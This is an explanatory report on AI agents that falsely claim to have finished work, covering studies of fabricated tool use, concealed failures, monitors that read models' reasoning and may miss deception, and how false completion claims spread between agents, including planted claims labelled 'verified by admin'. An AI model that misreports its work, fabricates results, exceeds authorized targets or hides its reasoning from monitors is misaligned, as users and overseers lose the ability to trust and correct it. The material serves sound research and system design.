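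One result from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* fits goal misgeneralization somewhat better. When three models had a second task to do after a failed download, they often didn't mention the failure. Without the second task, the rate fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 90% to 76% for Kimi K2, but hardly changed for GLM-4.5. The researchers suspect that the models were trained mainly on single tasks and had not learned to report on each part of a longer job. But the second task also gave the agents something successful to report, which a careless grader could have rewarded. The same model could easily have learned false reporting in both ways.

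### Error or deception?

In an early investigation of whether models mislead people about their work, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 2025. The model had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, it often invented more details to support them.

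Transluce suggested that training on correct final answers might encourage this behavior. It also pointed out that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it no longer had the information it needed. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Guo and colleagues tested the question more systematically in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They ran 11 models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and made something ordinary go wrong in each task. The users never encouraged the agent to lie. GPT-5, also one of the tested models, judged whether the final response disclosed the problem. Each row in the table is one type of task.

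| What goes wrong | What the agent does | Average | Range across models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answers without disclosing it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answers without disclosing it | 76.4% | 55–90% | 75% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is nearby | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% | 42.5% |
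| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% | 72.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% | 0% |

Agents created a file and passed it off as the download in 22% of the runs where they had no download tool and 45% of the runs where the file did not exist. These figures are conservative, because an agent counted as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the content was made up.

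Telling three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the rate of concealed problems from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format also reduced it, by 40 percentage points for DeepSeek. A multiple-choice format leaves no obvious place to write "I couldn't open the file". Developers often require fixed formats to make a system more dependable, but the requirement can also increase concealment.

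AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a broader account in the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, drawing on firsthand work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. These models often stopped before finishing large tasks, claimed to be done, and played down problems in their write-ups. In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported the task as done without mentioning them. When Greenblatt later asked about the machines, the model knew about the failure.

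Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model tries to look as though it has performed well, at the expense of other goals if necessary. Greenblatt attributes it to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check. Training may have taught models to skip the parts where they were likely to fail visibly and to leave the omission out of their reports. On this view, the behavior comes from habits that earned reward and from motivated reasoning, and does not require a coherent plan to deceive.

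This is one experienced user's account, and Greenblatt acknowledges that the way he uses the models makes such problems more common. His tasks were often very difficult, hard to check, and left to agents working alone for long periods. Greenblatt expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with the model on ordinary software.

The logout run shows why many people would call false reports errors. The agent's report matched the page it saw, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Qwen's reasoning can also look like an honest mistake, because the model argued its way to the conclusion that the action had worked. Even Guo and colleagues, who use the word "deception", describe the behavior as emergent rather than as a learned malicious policy.

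Error is a much less likely explanation when the agent does extra work to support a false report, such as fabricating a download, which is hard to do by mistake. In some of Guo and colleagues' logs, the agent also had the relevant information. One agent recorded "Dose found: None" for a drug and then answered with a specific dose.

Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, requests beyond its abilities and found that its written reasoning often revealed intentional deception. They note that when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether to blame hallucination, a wish to please the user, or deliberate deception.

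When asked, Greenblatt's models usually admitted immediately that they had not finished. This suggests that they had the information when they wrote their reports, but not that they used it. The question may have prompted them to reread their transcripts for the first time. Greenblatt notes this uncertainty and warns against trusting a model's explanation of its own motives. When confronted, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, but another AI reading the transcript might have drawn the same conclusion.

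Anthropic's honesty research has used a stricter standard, which counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. By this standard, the invented drug dose is a strong candidate for a lie, the logout report is not, and many of Greenblatt's cases are unresolved.

The right fix for false reports depends on whether they are mistakes or a learned habit. Clearer error messages from tools should help an agent that is mistaken, but one that has learned to announce success needs different rewards. Better tools alone are unlikely to be enough, since clearer feedback in Chen and colleagues' simulated houses helped one model far more than another.

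### Training agents to admit failure

For GPT-5, the successor to o3, OpenAI tried to change the reward. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Because OpenAI made the tasks impossible, any claim of full success must be false, and no one has to inspect the work to grade it.

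OpenAI then used a monitor to read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Besides completion reports, these figures include cases in which the model decided not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. This was the only category in which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3.

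In a test on labeled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags could be lower in real traffic, where deception is rarer and there are more honest conversations to flag by mistake. The comparison between the models is therefore more informative than either rate.

In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 never concealed that a file it was asked to download did not exist, and they think OpenAI's training is the likely reason. It still wrote substitute files but labeled them as synthetic. When the download tool was missing, however, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs, about the same as the average model. The model seems to have learned to admit some kinds of failure without learning to report honestly in general.

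The GPT-5.6 models' overclaims on OverclaimBench came from tasks that could be completed, which are harder to grade than impossible ones. To reward an honest account of a partly finished file review, the grader has to check the transcript or the state to see which files the agent opened.

Rewarding an agent for admitting failure on possible tasks can also discourage it from trying. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success and can either try or give up at once. If success earns 1 and admitting failure earns h, trying earns 0.3 × (1 − h) more on average than giving up. That is 0.24 points if h is 0.2, but only 0.06 if h is 0.8. Even a small penalty for long runs could then teach the agent to give up immediately. Developers therefore have to balance encouraging honest failure reports against encouraging effort, which is easier when reliable checks lower the expected reward for false reports.

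Other parts of training may still reward apparent success. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributed this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task", and that the examples included made-up research results. Misbehavior this serious occurred in only about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, but the same overeagerness could lead a model to claim it had finished a task when it had not.

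New forms of misreporting can appear after developers have dealt with the old ones. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI added tests for two deceptive behaviors it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including the use of a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Greenblatt argues that companies improve most on the behavior they measure, while users keep moving to harder tasks at the limit of what the models can do. Scores on a fixed test could then rise steadily even if users' experience on new tasks did not improve.

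In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problems described in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. These estimates were for tasks as demanding for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

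OpenAI has since made some progress. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes changes at several stages of training, from the initial data to grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Neither result measures honest reporting, since an agent can stay within its limits and still falsely claim to have finished.

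Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI relied on written reasoning to compare o3 with GPT-5, so the same method could now miss more cases of deception. A lower rate of flagged deception could therefore mean either that the model deceives users less often or that its reasoning reveals less when it does.

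## How a false report passes from agent to agent

In a multi-agent system, the first reader of a false report is usually another agent. That agent normally can't see the transcript behind the report, and it has its own task to finish. If it accepts and repeats the claim, the next agent receives it from what looks like a second source.

### From transcript to shared memory

In the invented example of 12 database backups, the twelfth backup times out, but the subagent running it still reports "success". Suppose the system also keeps a shared status file that every agent reads before it starts a task. A week later, a cleanup agent has to delete old database copies, but only where a newer backup exists. The table traces the claim about the twelfth database.

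| Step | What the next reader sees | Evidence lost | Authority gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subagent reports to the coordinator | "Database 12: success" | The timeout error | The claim comes from the agent responsible for the backup |
| The coordinator merges the reports | "All 12 backed up" | Which subagent claimed what, and in what words | One statement covers the whole job |
| The coordinator updates the status file | "Backups complete, 3 March" | The fact that nobody looked in storage | The claim is now a dated entry in the official record |
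| The cleanup agent cites the file | "Backups confirmed, old copies deleted" | The difference between reading the file and checking storage | A second agent seems to have confirmed the claim |

Each step makes the claim harder to check and gives the next agent less reason to check it. At the first step, the coordinator could still ask the subagent for its log. By the last step, the cleanup agent would have to suspect an official record and trace the entry back to one of 12 transcripts.

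Until the cleanup agent writes "confirmed", only the subagent has misreported its own evidence. But a summary can also turn an honest report into a false one. If the subagent had written "the tool stopped responding, but the backup probably finished", a coordinator that had to fill in "done" or "failed" might have written "done" and dropped the doubt the subagent had disclosed.

### A number that agents kept verifying

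Failure-First's *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a real case of a claim gaining authority in this way. Failure-First is an AI safety research project whose agents shared two files, one for coordination notes and one for official statistics. According to the statistics file, a language model had graded 17,311 of the project's test results and 220 were still ungraded. When a person finally queried the database, they found 10,944 graded results and 6,342 ungraded ones.

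The totals are close, at 17,531 and 17,286, so the file's count of results was roughly right, but its record of how much of the grading was finished was badly wrong.

The files' version history showed that the number remained while successive agents changed the "Last verified" date without querying the database and added phrases such as "verified against DB". In at least one case, an agent checked the statistics file against the coordination notes, but both contained numbers from the same unverified source, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right.

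Failure-First blames a workflow that encouraged agents to finish tasks quickly and never required them to query the database before changing the date. The account is self-published and covers a single case. It is better evidence of how a wrong number persists than of how one arises, because the project could not identify the session in which the number first appeared. We don't know whether an agent invented it or ran a faulty query.

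False claims can also persist in an agent's own memory. The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a startup, HurumoAI, and staffed it almost entirely with AI agents. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how the chief technology officer, an agent named Ash, reported that mobile performance was up 40% when no development work had taken place. Claims that agents made up stayed in their memory, and they later recalled them as fact.

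Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was invented. This is one employer's impression, but the memory problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. An agent that retrieves "performance up 40%" a month later can't tell from the sentence alone whether the improvement was measured or invented.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, give a general account of how claims gain unearned authority. They define a claim's warrant as the chain of justification that connects it to observations through valid rules of inference. A system launders a claim when four conditions hold:

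1. The claim starts with weak warrant.
2. It crosses a boundary, such as a tool call.
3. The system treats what comes out as strongly warranted.
4. Nothing along the way added a new observation or a validated rule of inference.

In one example, an agent consults a tool called "risk expert", which is another language model. The tool returns "High risk", and the surrounding software records this as a tool result, as it would a reading from a database, so the agent treats a guess as a measurement. In another example, a second agent reads the first agent's claim and approves it without checking anything else, and the system marks the claim as "validated".

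Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish three kinds of tools. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return facts about the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims. Laundering happens when a system records a generator's output as an observation.

Subagents fit this description well because coding tools often start them through a tool call. In Claude Code, for example, a subagent's report is the result of a call to the Agent tool. In the backup example, "success" from a subagent can therefore look much like "success" from the backup program. If the coordinator then counts 12 such messages, it has an exact count of the claims of success, some of which may be false.

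The paper also contains a theorem about systems that treat agents' and tools' outputs as the same kind of claim, accept every tool result as an observation, and let claims from language models influence which claims they accept. In these systems, some claims help justify themselves, and a better model doesn't remove the circularity. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the paper doesn't measure how often real systems satisfy them or how much harm results.

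The account is also too strict for many subagents. The "risk expert" sees only what the first agent sent it, whereas a backup subagent runs commands and reads their results, so its report has some connection to what happened. Romanchuk and Bondar's weaker principle, warrant erosion, fits this case better. It holds that the link between a claim and its evidence is not automatically preserved when a model interprets or rewrites the claim. The subagent's report is still evidence, but its strength depends on how often such reports are false.

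### Twelve reports combined

Suppose each of the 12 backups fails with probability p = 0.1, and a subagent whose backup fails reports success with probability q = 0.5. Subagents whose backups work always report success. We also assume independence, meaning that neither a failure nor a false report at one database changes the chances at another. For n databases:

- P(a given backup is reported done) = (1 − p) + pq = 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95
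- P(all n are reported done) = (1 − p + pq)ⁿ = 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54
- P(all n are done) = (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28
- P(all n are done, given that all are reported done) = ((1 − p) / (1 − p + pq))ⁿ = (0.9 / 0.95)¹² ≈ 0.52

The last line is the third line divided by the second, because all 12 backups can be done only if all 12 subagents report success.

A subagent's report of success raises the probability that its backup exists from 90% to almost 95%, so each subagent is fairly reliable on its own. But the coordinator's announcement "all 12 backed up" is only slightly more likely to be true than false. The coordinator makes it in 54% of jobs, correctly in 28% and wrongly in 26%.

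The table shows how the result depends on the subagents' honesty, with the failure rate fixed at 10%.

| Share of failures reported as success | All 12 reported done | All 12 really done, when reported so |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 88% |
| 50% | 54% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 28% |

As the subagents become less honest, the coordinator reports success more often. Someone who judges the system by the share of jobs it reports as complete would therefore prefer the one in the last row.

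The failure and false-report rates in the example are invented. In Advani's customer-service data, at least 7% of claims of success were false. At that rate, twelve independent claims would all be true at most 42% of the time.

Real failures are often correlated. If a full disk caused all 12 backups to fail together, but each subagent decided independently what to report, the chance that all 12 would falsely report success would be 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000, so almost every announcement that all 12 were backed up would be true. If the reports were also linked, so that all 12 were honest or all 12 were false, about 95% of these announcements would be true, but each false one would mean that no backup existed.

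### What happens when agents have to delegate

The calculation assumes that the coordinator only adds up what it receives. Smyth and colleagues tested real coordinators in a controlled experiment with the file reviews from OverclaimBench. They ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, for a total of 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, they told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine the findings itself. In the other half, they prohibited subagents.

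Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a delegated review was incomplete, agents rarely disclosed this in the final report. Depending on the model, 83–100% of these reports were misleading because of an overclaim or omission. Across all six models, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them.

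The two percentages describe different sets of runs, because delegation also reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Comparing them doesn't by itself show that delegation makes agents less honest. We can recover the counts for all runs from the published percentages.

| Result | Subagents prohibited (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 (43.0%) | 405 (67.5%) |
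| Claimed a full review falsely | 207 (34.5%) | 98 (16.3%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 69 (11.5%) | 85 (14.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 66 (11.0%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Misleading in total | 276 (46.0%) | 183 (30.5%) |

A user who required delegation would therefore have received a misleading report in 30.5% of runs, compared with 46% without delegation. A report that admitted no gap was also more trustworthy, because the review was actually complete in at most 69% of such cases with delegation and 48% without.

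The fall in admitted gaps, from 66 to 12, has at least two possible explanations. Delegation may have helped the agent complete many of the reviews in which it would otherwise have admitted a gap, so the reviews that stayed incomplete were those in which it would have misled the user anyway. Or coordinators may have admitted fewer gaps because they no longer knew which files had gone unread. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether a false claim began with a subagent or with the coordinator, because Smyth and colleagues pooled everything the agents had read.

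The results for Claude Sonnet 5 fit the second explanation somewhat better. With subagents, its incomplete reviews fell from 74 to 57, but its misleading reports rose from 45 to 48. Fourteen of its reports with subagents neither claimed a full review nor admitted the gap, which never happened without subagents. The rise in misleading reports could easily be chance, but better coverage clearly did not greatly reduce them for this model.

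According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The remark does not include a rate. In the experiment, Opus 5 left only 6 of its 100 delegated reviews incomplete, and 5 of those were misleading. Delegation helped this model a great deal overall, but users could not see most of the remaining gaps.

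### A model of how a claim spreads

In larger systems, many agents read one another's messages over several rounds. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads through such a system. An agent adopts the claim if its output asserts it or depends on it. A cleanup agent that deletes old copies because it assumes the backups exist has adopted the claim, even if it never mentions the backups. An agent that repeats the claim to reject it has not adopted it.

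The model uses these quantities:

- s_i(t) is the adoption probability, the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- S(t) is the error coverage, the average of s_i(t) over all n agents.
- β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it on to a given reader in one round.
- δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for example because it checks the facts.

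In each round, an agent either keeps a claim it has already adopted or picks it up from someone else:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. If β is 0.37 and two of these agents have certainly adopted the claim, the chance that agent i adopts it is 1 − 0.63² = 0.60. With three such agents, it is 0.75. The formula treats each repetition as a separate chance to persuade the reader, even if they all came from the same subagent.

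Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage, S(t), rising above a threshold τ and staying there for a set number of rounds. If τ is 0.7 and four of five agents rely on the missing backup for that many rounds, coverage stays at 0.8 and the system has reached false consensus.

They also derive a condition for early growth. Let A be the table that records which agents read which others, and let ρ(A) be its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed a claim back through the group. When few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to grow if

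βρ(A) > δ.

For six agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 5. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to decentralized teams. With these values, βρ(A) is 1.85, far above δ, so growth is almost certain. The condition is less useful for a strict one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero but a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe their related risk score as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

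The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025 in all four team layouts that Xie and colleagues modeled, so agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it. The curves matched the data closely, but the researchers chose β and δ separately for each layout, so the match doesn't show that the model could predict how a claim would spread in a new system.

### Experiments with a planted claim

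Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six widely used multi-agent frameworks. Every agent eventually adopted the claim in five of them, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. The claim moved one agent at a time through chains, but reached nearly all agents within three steps when they broadcast to one another.

In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a central coordinator, the claim reached 100% of agents when it started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, it reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

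False completion reports normally start with a worker, as the notice did in the cases with the lower figures. I expect coordinators to adopt these reports more often than they adopted the notice, though the experiment did not test this. A coordinator can ignore a notice about a data source, but it has asked for the completion report and needs it to decide what to do next.

The 100% figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary false message. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models generally treat as more authoritative than messages from other agents. When they inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages instead, the claims reached the final product 46.7% of the time in one combination of framework and task, but the rate was close to zero in most others.

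This result changed when the claims included signs of authority, such as "verified by admin" or "per company policy". They then reached the final product in 85–100% of cases in five of the six frameworks. This was a simulated attack, whereas an agent that reports a failed backup as done is not trying to manipulate other agents. But the agents in the Failure-First case added similar labels to a wrong number during routine work. If the labels are as persuasive in that setting, a claim that other agents would at first have ignored could become hard to resist after a few updates.

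### Shortened messages and second routes

False information can also enter during the handoff between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of losing, delaying or altering messages between agents. They carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including web navigation, software repair and office work, with three model configurations.

A failure is silent if the run continues without an immediate failure signal and the task later fails. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content, but zero when the worker's evidence never reached the next agent. An agent waiting for a message can notice that it hasn't arrived, but a message with missing content can look complete.

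In one run, three required pieces of evidence disappeared on the way from a worker to a verifier, and the verifier accepted what was left. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required supporting evidence. The failure rates therefore include some cases in which the system had the right answer but had lost the evidence for it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of organizing the agents:

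- In the sequential workflow, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes its result to a decision agent.
- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the task to a worker and judges the evidence itself.
- The flat workflow is the sequential one with an extra line that carries the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.

Under faults, the flat workflow completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Almost all of this advantage came from faults in the evidence handoff, because they damaged the line to the verifier but left the direct line intact. When faults affected earlier requests or observations, the three workflows differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

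In a flat team, the extra line carries a second copy of the worker's evidence to the decision agent, which helps if the first copy gets lost. But if the worker writes "success" after a timeout, the decision agent receives the same false report twice, so the 53% figure does not show that flat teams resist false reports.

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), found a different ranking when the agents themselves were faulty. Hierarchical teams lost the least accuracy, about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for flat teams and 23.7 for linear ones. The researchers attribute this to a higher-level agent that saw several agents' answers to the same subtask and could notice when one was wrong. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the explanation helps reconcile the two studies, because in both the best arrangement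 gave the deciding agent a second source for the information that had gone wrong.

The backup coordinator assigned each database to one subagent, so it has no second source to check a report against. This kind of hierarchy lacks the protection that a second source gave the hierarchical teams in the 2024 study.

An agent can also recover lost information by looking again. In one set of website-administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed an observation while the worker was still browsing. In 82 of 110 runs, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the loss occurred at the final handoff instead, all 110 matched runs failed, and none made another tool call. In these systems, the agent that made the decision began after the last agent to look at the environment had finished.

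### Contradicting evidence that nobody uses

A false claim can also survive when the agents still have evidence against it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the first error to the final failure. In 26% of the runs, the first error was a fabrication, such as a made-up lookup result or a check that never took place. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the false information from the first error and used it again.

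The median chain had five recorded steps between the first error and the failure. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In 10 runs, a manager had already given its team a garbled or substituted task. A team can then truthfully report that it finished the task it was given, even though that was not the task originally requested.

In 72% of the failed runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on this evidence. Most often, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. Sometimes an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

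Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so the 88% figure does not measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected the error would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model also annotated the runs, and no human checked its labels. Some runs had an earlier human label, and in 59% of those the model placed the start of the error within one step of it, although the model and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

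An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, and in some of these the system retried or made a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the false information. A new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem soon came back in another form.

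## Why following a coordination protocol does not show that the work was done

A team of agents needs rules about who does which part of a job and when the job is over. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls these rules a coordination contract. They ensure that the agents followed the agreed procedure and reached a declared end. A verification contract would ensure that the result meets its specification. In the backup example, the coordination contract covers whether each of the 12 subagents received a database, ran, and handed in a report, while the verification contract covers whether storage contains 12 usable files.

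Romanchuk and Bondar do not consider the lack of verification a defect in the software that coordinates agents, because that software is meant to manage the flow of work and can do so perfectly without checking results. Problems arise when a person or another program treats the end of the procedure as proof that the result is right.

### A completion rule that accepts a false report

Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate the difference with a few lines of code they wrote as a schematic example. The code treats an agent's session as complete only if all three of its conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the twelfth backup, which timed out.

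| Condition | What the code checks | What the subagent does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has declared completion | "COMPLETE" appears in its output | Writes "COMPLETE" |
| No work is pending | The list of open tasks is empty | Marks its task as closed |
| The declaration is stable | There are at least two confirmations | Writes "COMPLETE" again |

The session counts as complete even though the file is still missing, because none of the rule's conditions involves checking storage. The rule does catch an agent that crashes or stops with tasks still open.

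The first condition would also accept the accurate failure report "INCOMPLETE: backup timed out", because "INCOMPLETE" contains "COMPLETE". A developer could fix this with a proper status field, but the agent would still choose what to write in it.

The third condition looks most like a real check, and it can filter out random slips. Suppose an agent is assigned a backup that can never succeed, and it wrongly declares completion in 10% of its attempts. The coordinator restarts the agent until it accepts a declaration of completion. If one declaration is enough, the chance that the coordinator accepts a false one within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the coordinator requires two in a row and the attempts are independent, the chance falls to 16%. But an agent that can see its earlier declaration may repeat it. If it always does, the chance is 86%.

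The rule also gives the coordinator no way to end a session when an agent honestly reports failure. Unless the developer adds a limit, the coordinator will reject every such report and keep going until an agent falsely reports success.

Romanchuk and Bondar's second example is a function that validates an agent's output by searching for the text "tests: pass". It would accept "tests: passed 3 of 40". A stricter search would still check only the report's format, because an agent can write the same text whether or not it ran any tests.

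### The same messages in two worlds

A cleverer rule would not solve the problem if it still acted only on the messages the coordinator receives. If those messages are the same whether the twelfth backup exists or is missing, the rule will make the same decision in both cases. A rule that announces "backed up" when the file exists will therefore also announce it when the file is missing.

In practice the messages usually differ somewhat, because subagents admit some of their failures. We can measure how much this helps. Let P(A) be the probability that the coordinator's messages fall in some set A when the backup exists, and let Q(A) be the same probability when it is missing. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any set can produce:

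TV = max over A of [P(A) − Q(A)].

It is 0 if the messages are equally likely in both worlds and 1 if no message can occur in both. Now let A be the set of messages that a rule accepts as proof of a backup, and assume that the two worlds are equally likely. The rule makes an error when it rejects a real backup or accepts a missing one, so

average error = ½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½[1 − (P(A) − Q(A))] ≥ (1 − TV)/2.

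The last step holds because P(A) − Q(A) cannot exceed TV. The best rule accepts exactly the messages that are at least as likely with the backup as without it. A rule that makes random choices does no better, because its error is an average of the errors of fixed rules.

For example, if subagents always report success when a backup works and report success half the time when it fails, TV is 0.5. The coordinator then makes the wrong decision at least 25% of the time.

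Advani's AppWorld data give a more realistic case. Of the failed runs with a usable status field, 75.8% contained "success". If every successful run contained it too, TV would be 0.242. Someone judging whether a run succeeded from the status field alone would then be wrong at least 37.9% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. For the two agent designs that wrote "success" every time, TV is zero, so reading the field is no better than tossing a coin.

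Real tasks often succeed much more than half the time, which lowers the coordinator's error rate without making the reports more informative. If 10% of backups fail and the subagents report all of them as successes, a coordinator that accepts every report is wrong 10% of the time, the same as if it had assumed success without reading the reports.

The bound depends on what the coordinator receives. The subagent's log contains a timeout error, which is much more likely when the backup is missing, so a coordinator that read the log could make better decisions than one that received only the summary "success".

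### Why more discussion does not help

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a related theorem that does not need probabilities. Let Ω(x) be what a decision maker observes in world x, and let C(x) be the set of actions that are valid there. A policy that always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y, all the worlds that produce y have a valid action in common:

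⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all x with Ω(x) = y.

The policy has to take the same action in all worlds that look alike, so that action must be valid in each of them. Conversely, if every group of look-alike worlds has a shared valid action, the policy can choose it.

If an agent cannot tell whether a backup succeeded but must report either "done" or "not done", neither answer is guaranteed to be true. If allowed, it would be able to report truthfully that it could not confirm the backup. The theorem therefore gives a reason to include "unconfirmed" in status fields, since offering only "done" and "not done" can force an agent to guess.

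Heng also shows that if k worlds look the same and each needs a different action, no policy can guarantee a success rate above 1/k, even by guessing at random. For two worlds, this limit is one half, which matches the earlier bound when TV is zero.

A corollary applies the theorem to teams. If agents only exchange messages computed from what they have already seen, discussion cannot help them distinguish between situations that their combined observations left indistinguishable. A reviewer who reads only the subagent's report can add an opinion about the report, but no new information about storage.

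A protocol can pass on evidence of a failure only if some agent has observed it. When the backup times out, the evidence is in the subagent's transcript, and a better protocol could pass it on. But when the tool returns "success" without writing a file, no agent has seen anything wrong, so one of them has to make a new check, such as looking for the file.

Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which the model GPT-6 Sol had to name the current version of a setting from a log of 60 changes. With the full log, it solved all 40 under every setup. Heng then hid the last event, which left three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 right.

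| Setup with the last event hidden | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 or 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that cannot show the hidden event | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can show it | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

The scores were near chance, as the theorem requires when the prompts contain no clue to the answer. The drop in the model's stated confidence from 100% to between 35% and 45% is more informative, because it shows that the model detected that something was missing. That was relatively easy because the log visibly lacked an event, whereas a tool that wrongly returns "success" leaves no such gap.

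Observations can also become outdated. In another of Heng's experiments, on customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, the environment undid a change the agent had made without telling the agent. Agents whose actions were checked only at the time of each tool call scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When the surrounding software detected the reversal and notified the agent, the agent redid the change in all 15 runs. Without that notice, an agent can accurately report that it made a change and still be wrong about the final state.

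Agents' individual reports can all be true while the combined report is false. Suppose one pair of agents confirms that settings A and B match, a second pair confirms that B and C match, and a third confirms that A and C differ, as its instructions require. Each requirement is reasonable alone, but no configuration satisfies all three. When Heng had agents merge vocabularies while each saw only part of the data, 9 of 40 merges contained conflicts of this general kind. Checks between pairs found none of them, while a check of the whole network found all nine.

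### What consensus guarantees

Distributed computing has long had protocols that let machines agree even when some of them fail. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and have to agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. Faults in which a participant may do anything, including sending different messages to different participants, are now called "Byzantine". The loyal generals should all choose the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them choose a bad one. The paper explicitly leaves "bad plan" undefined.

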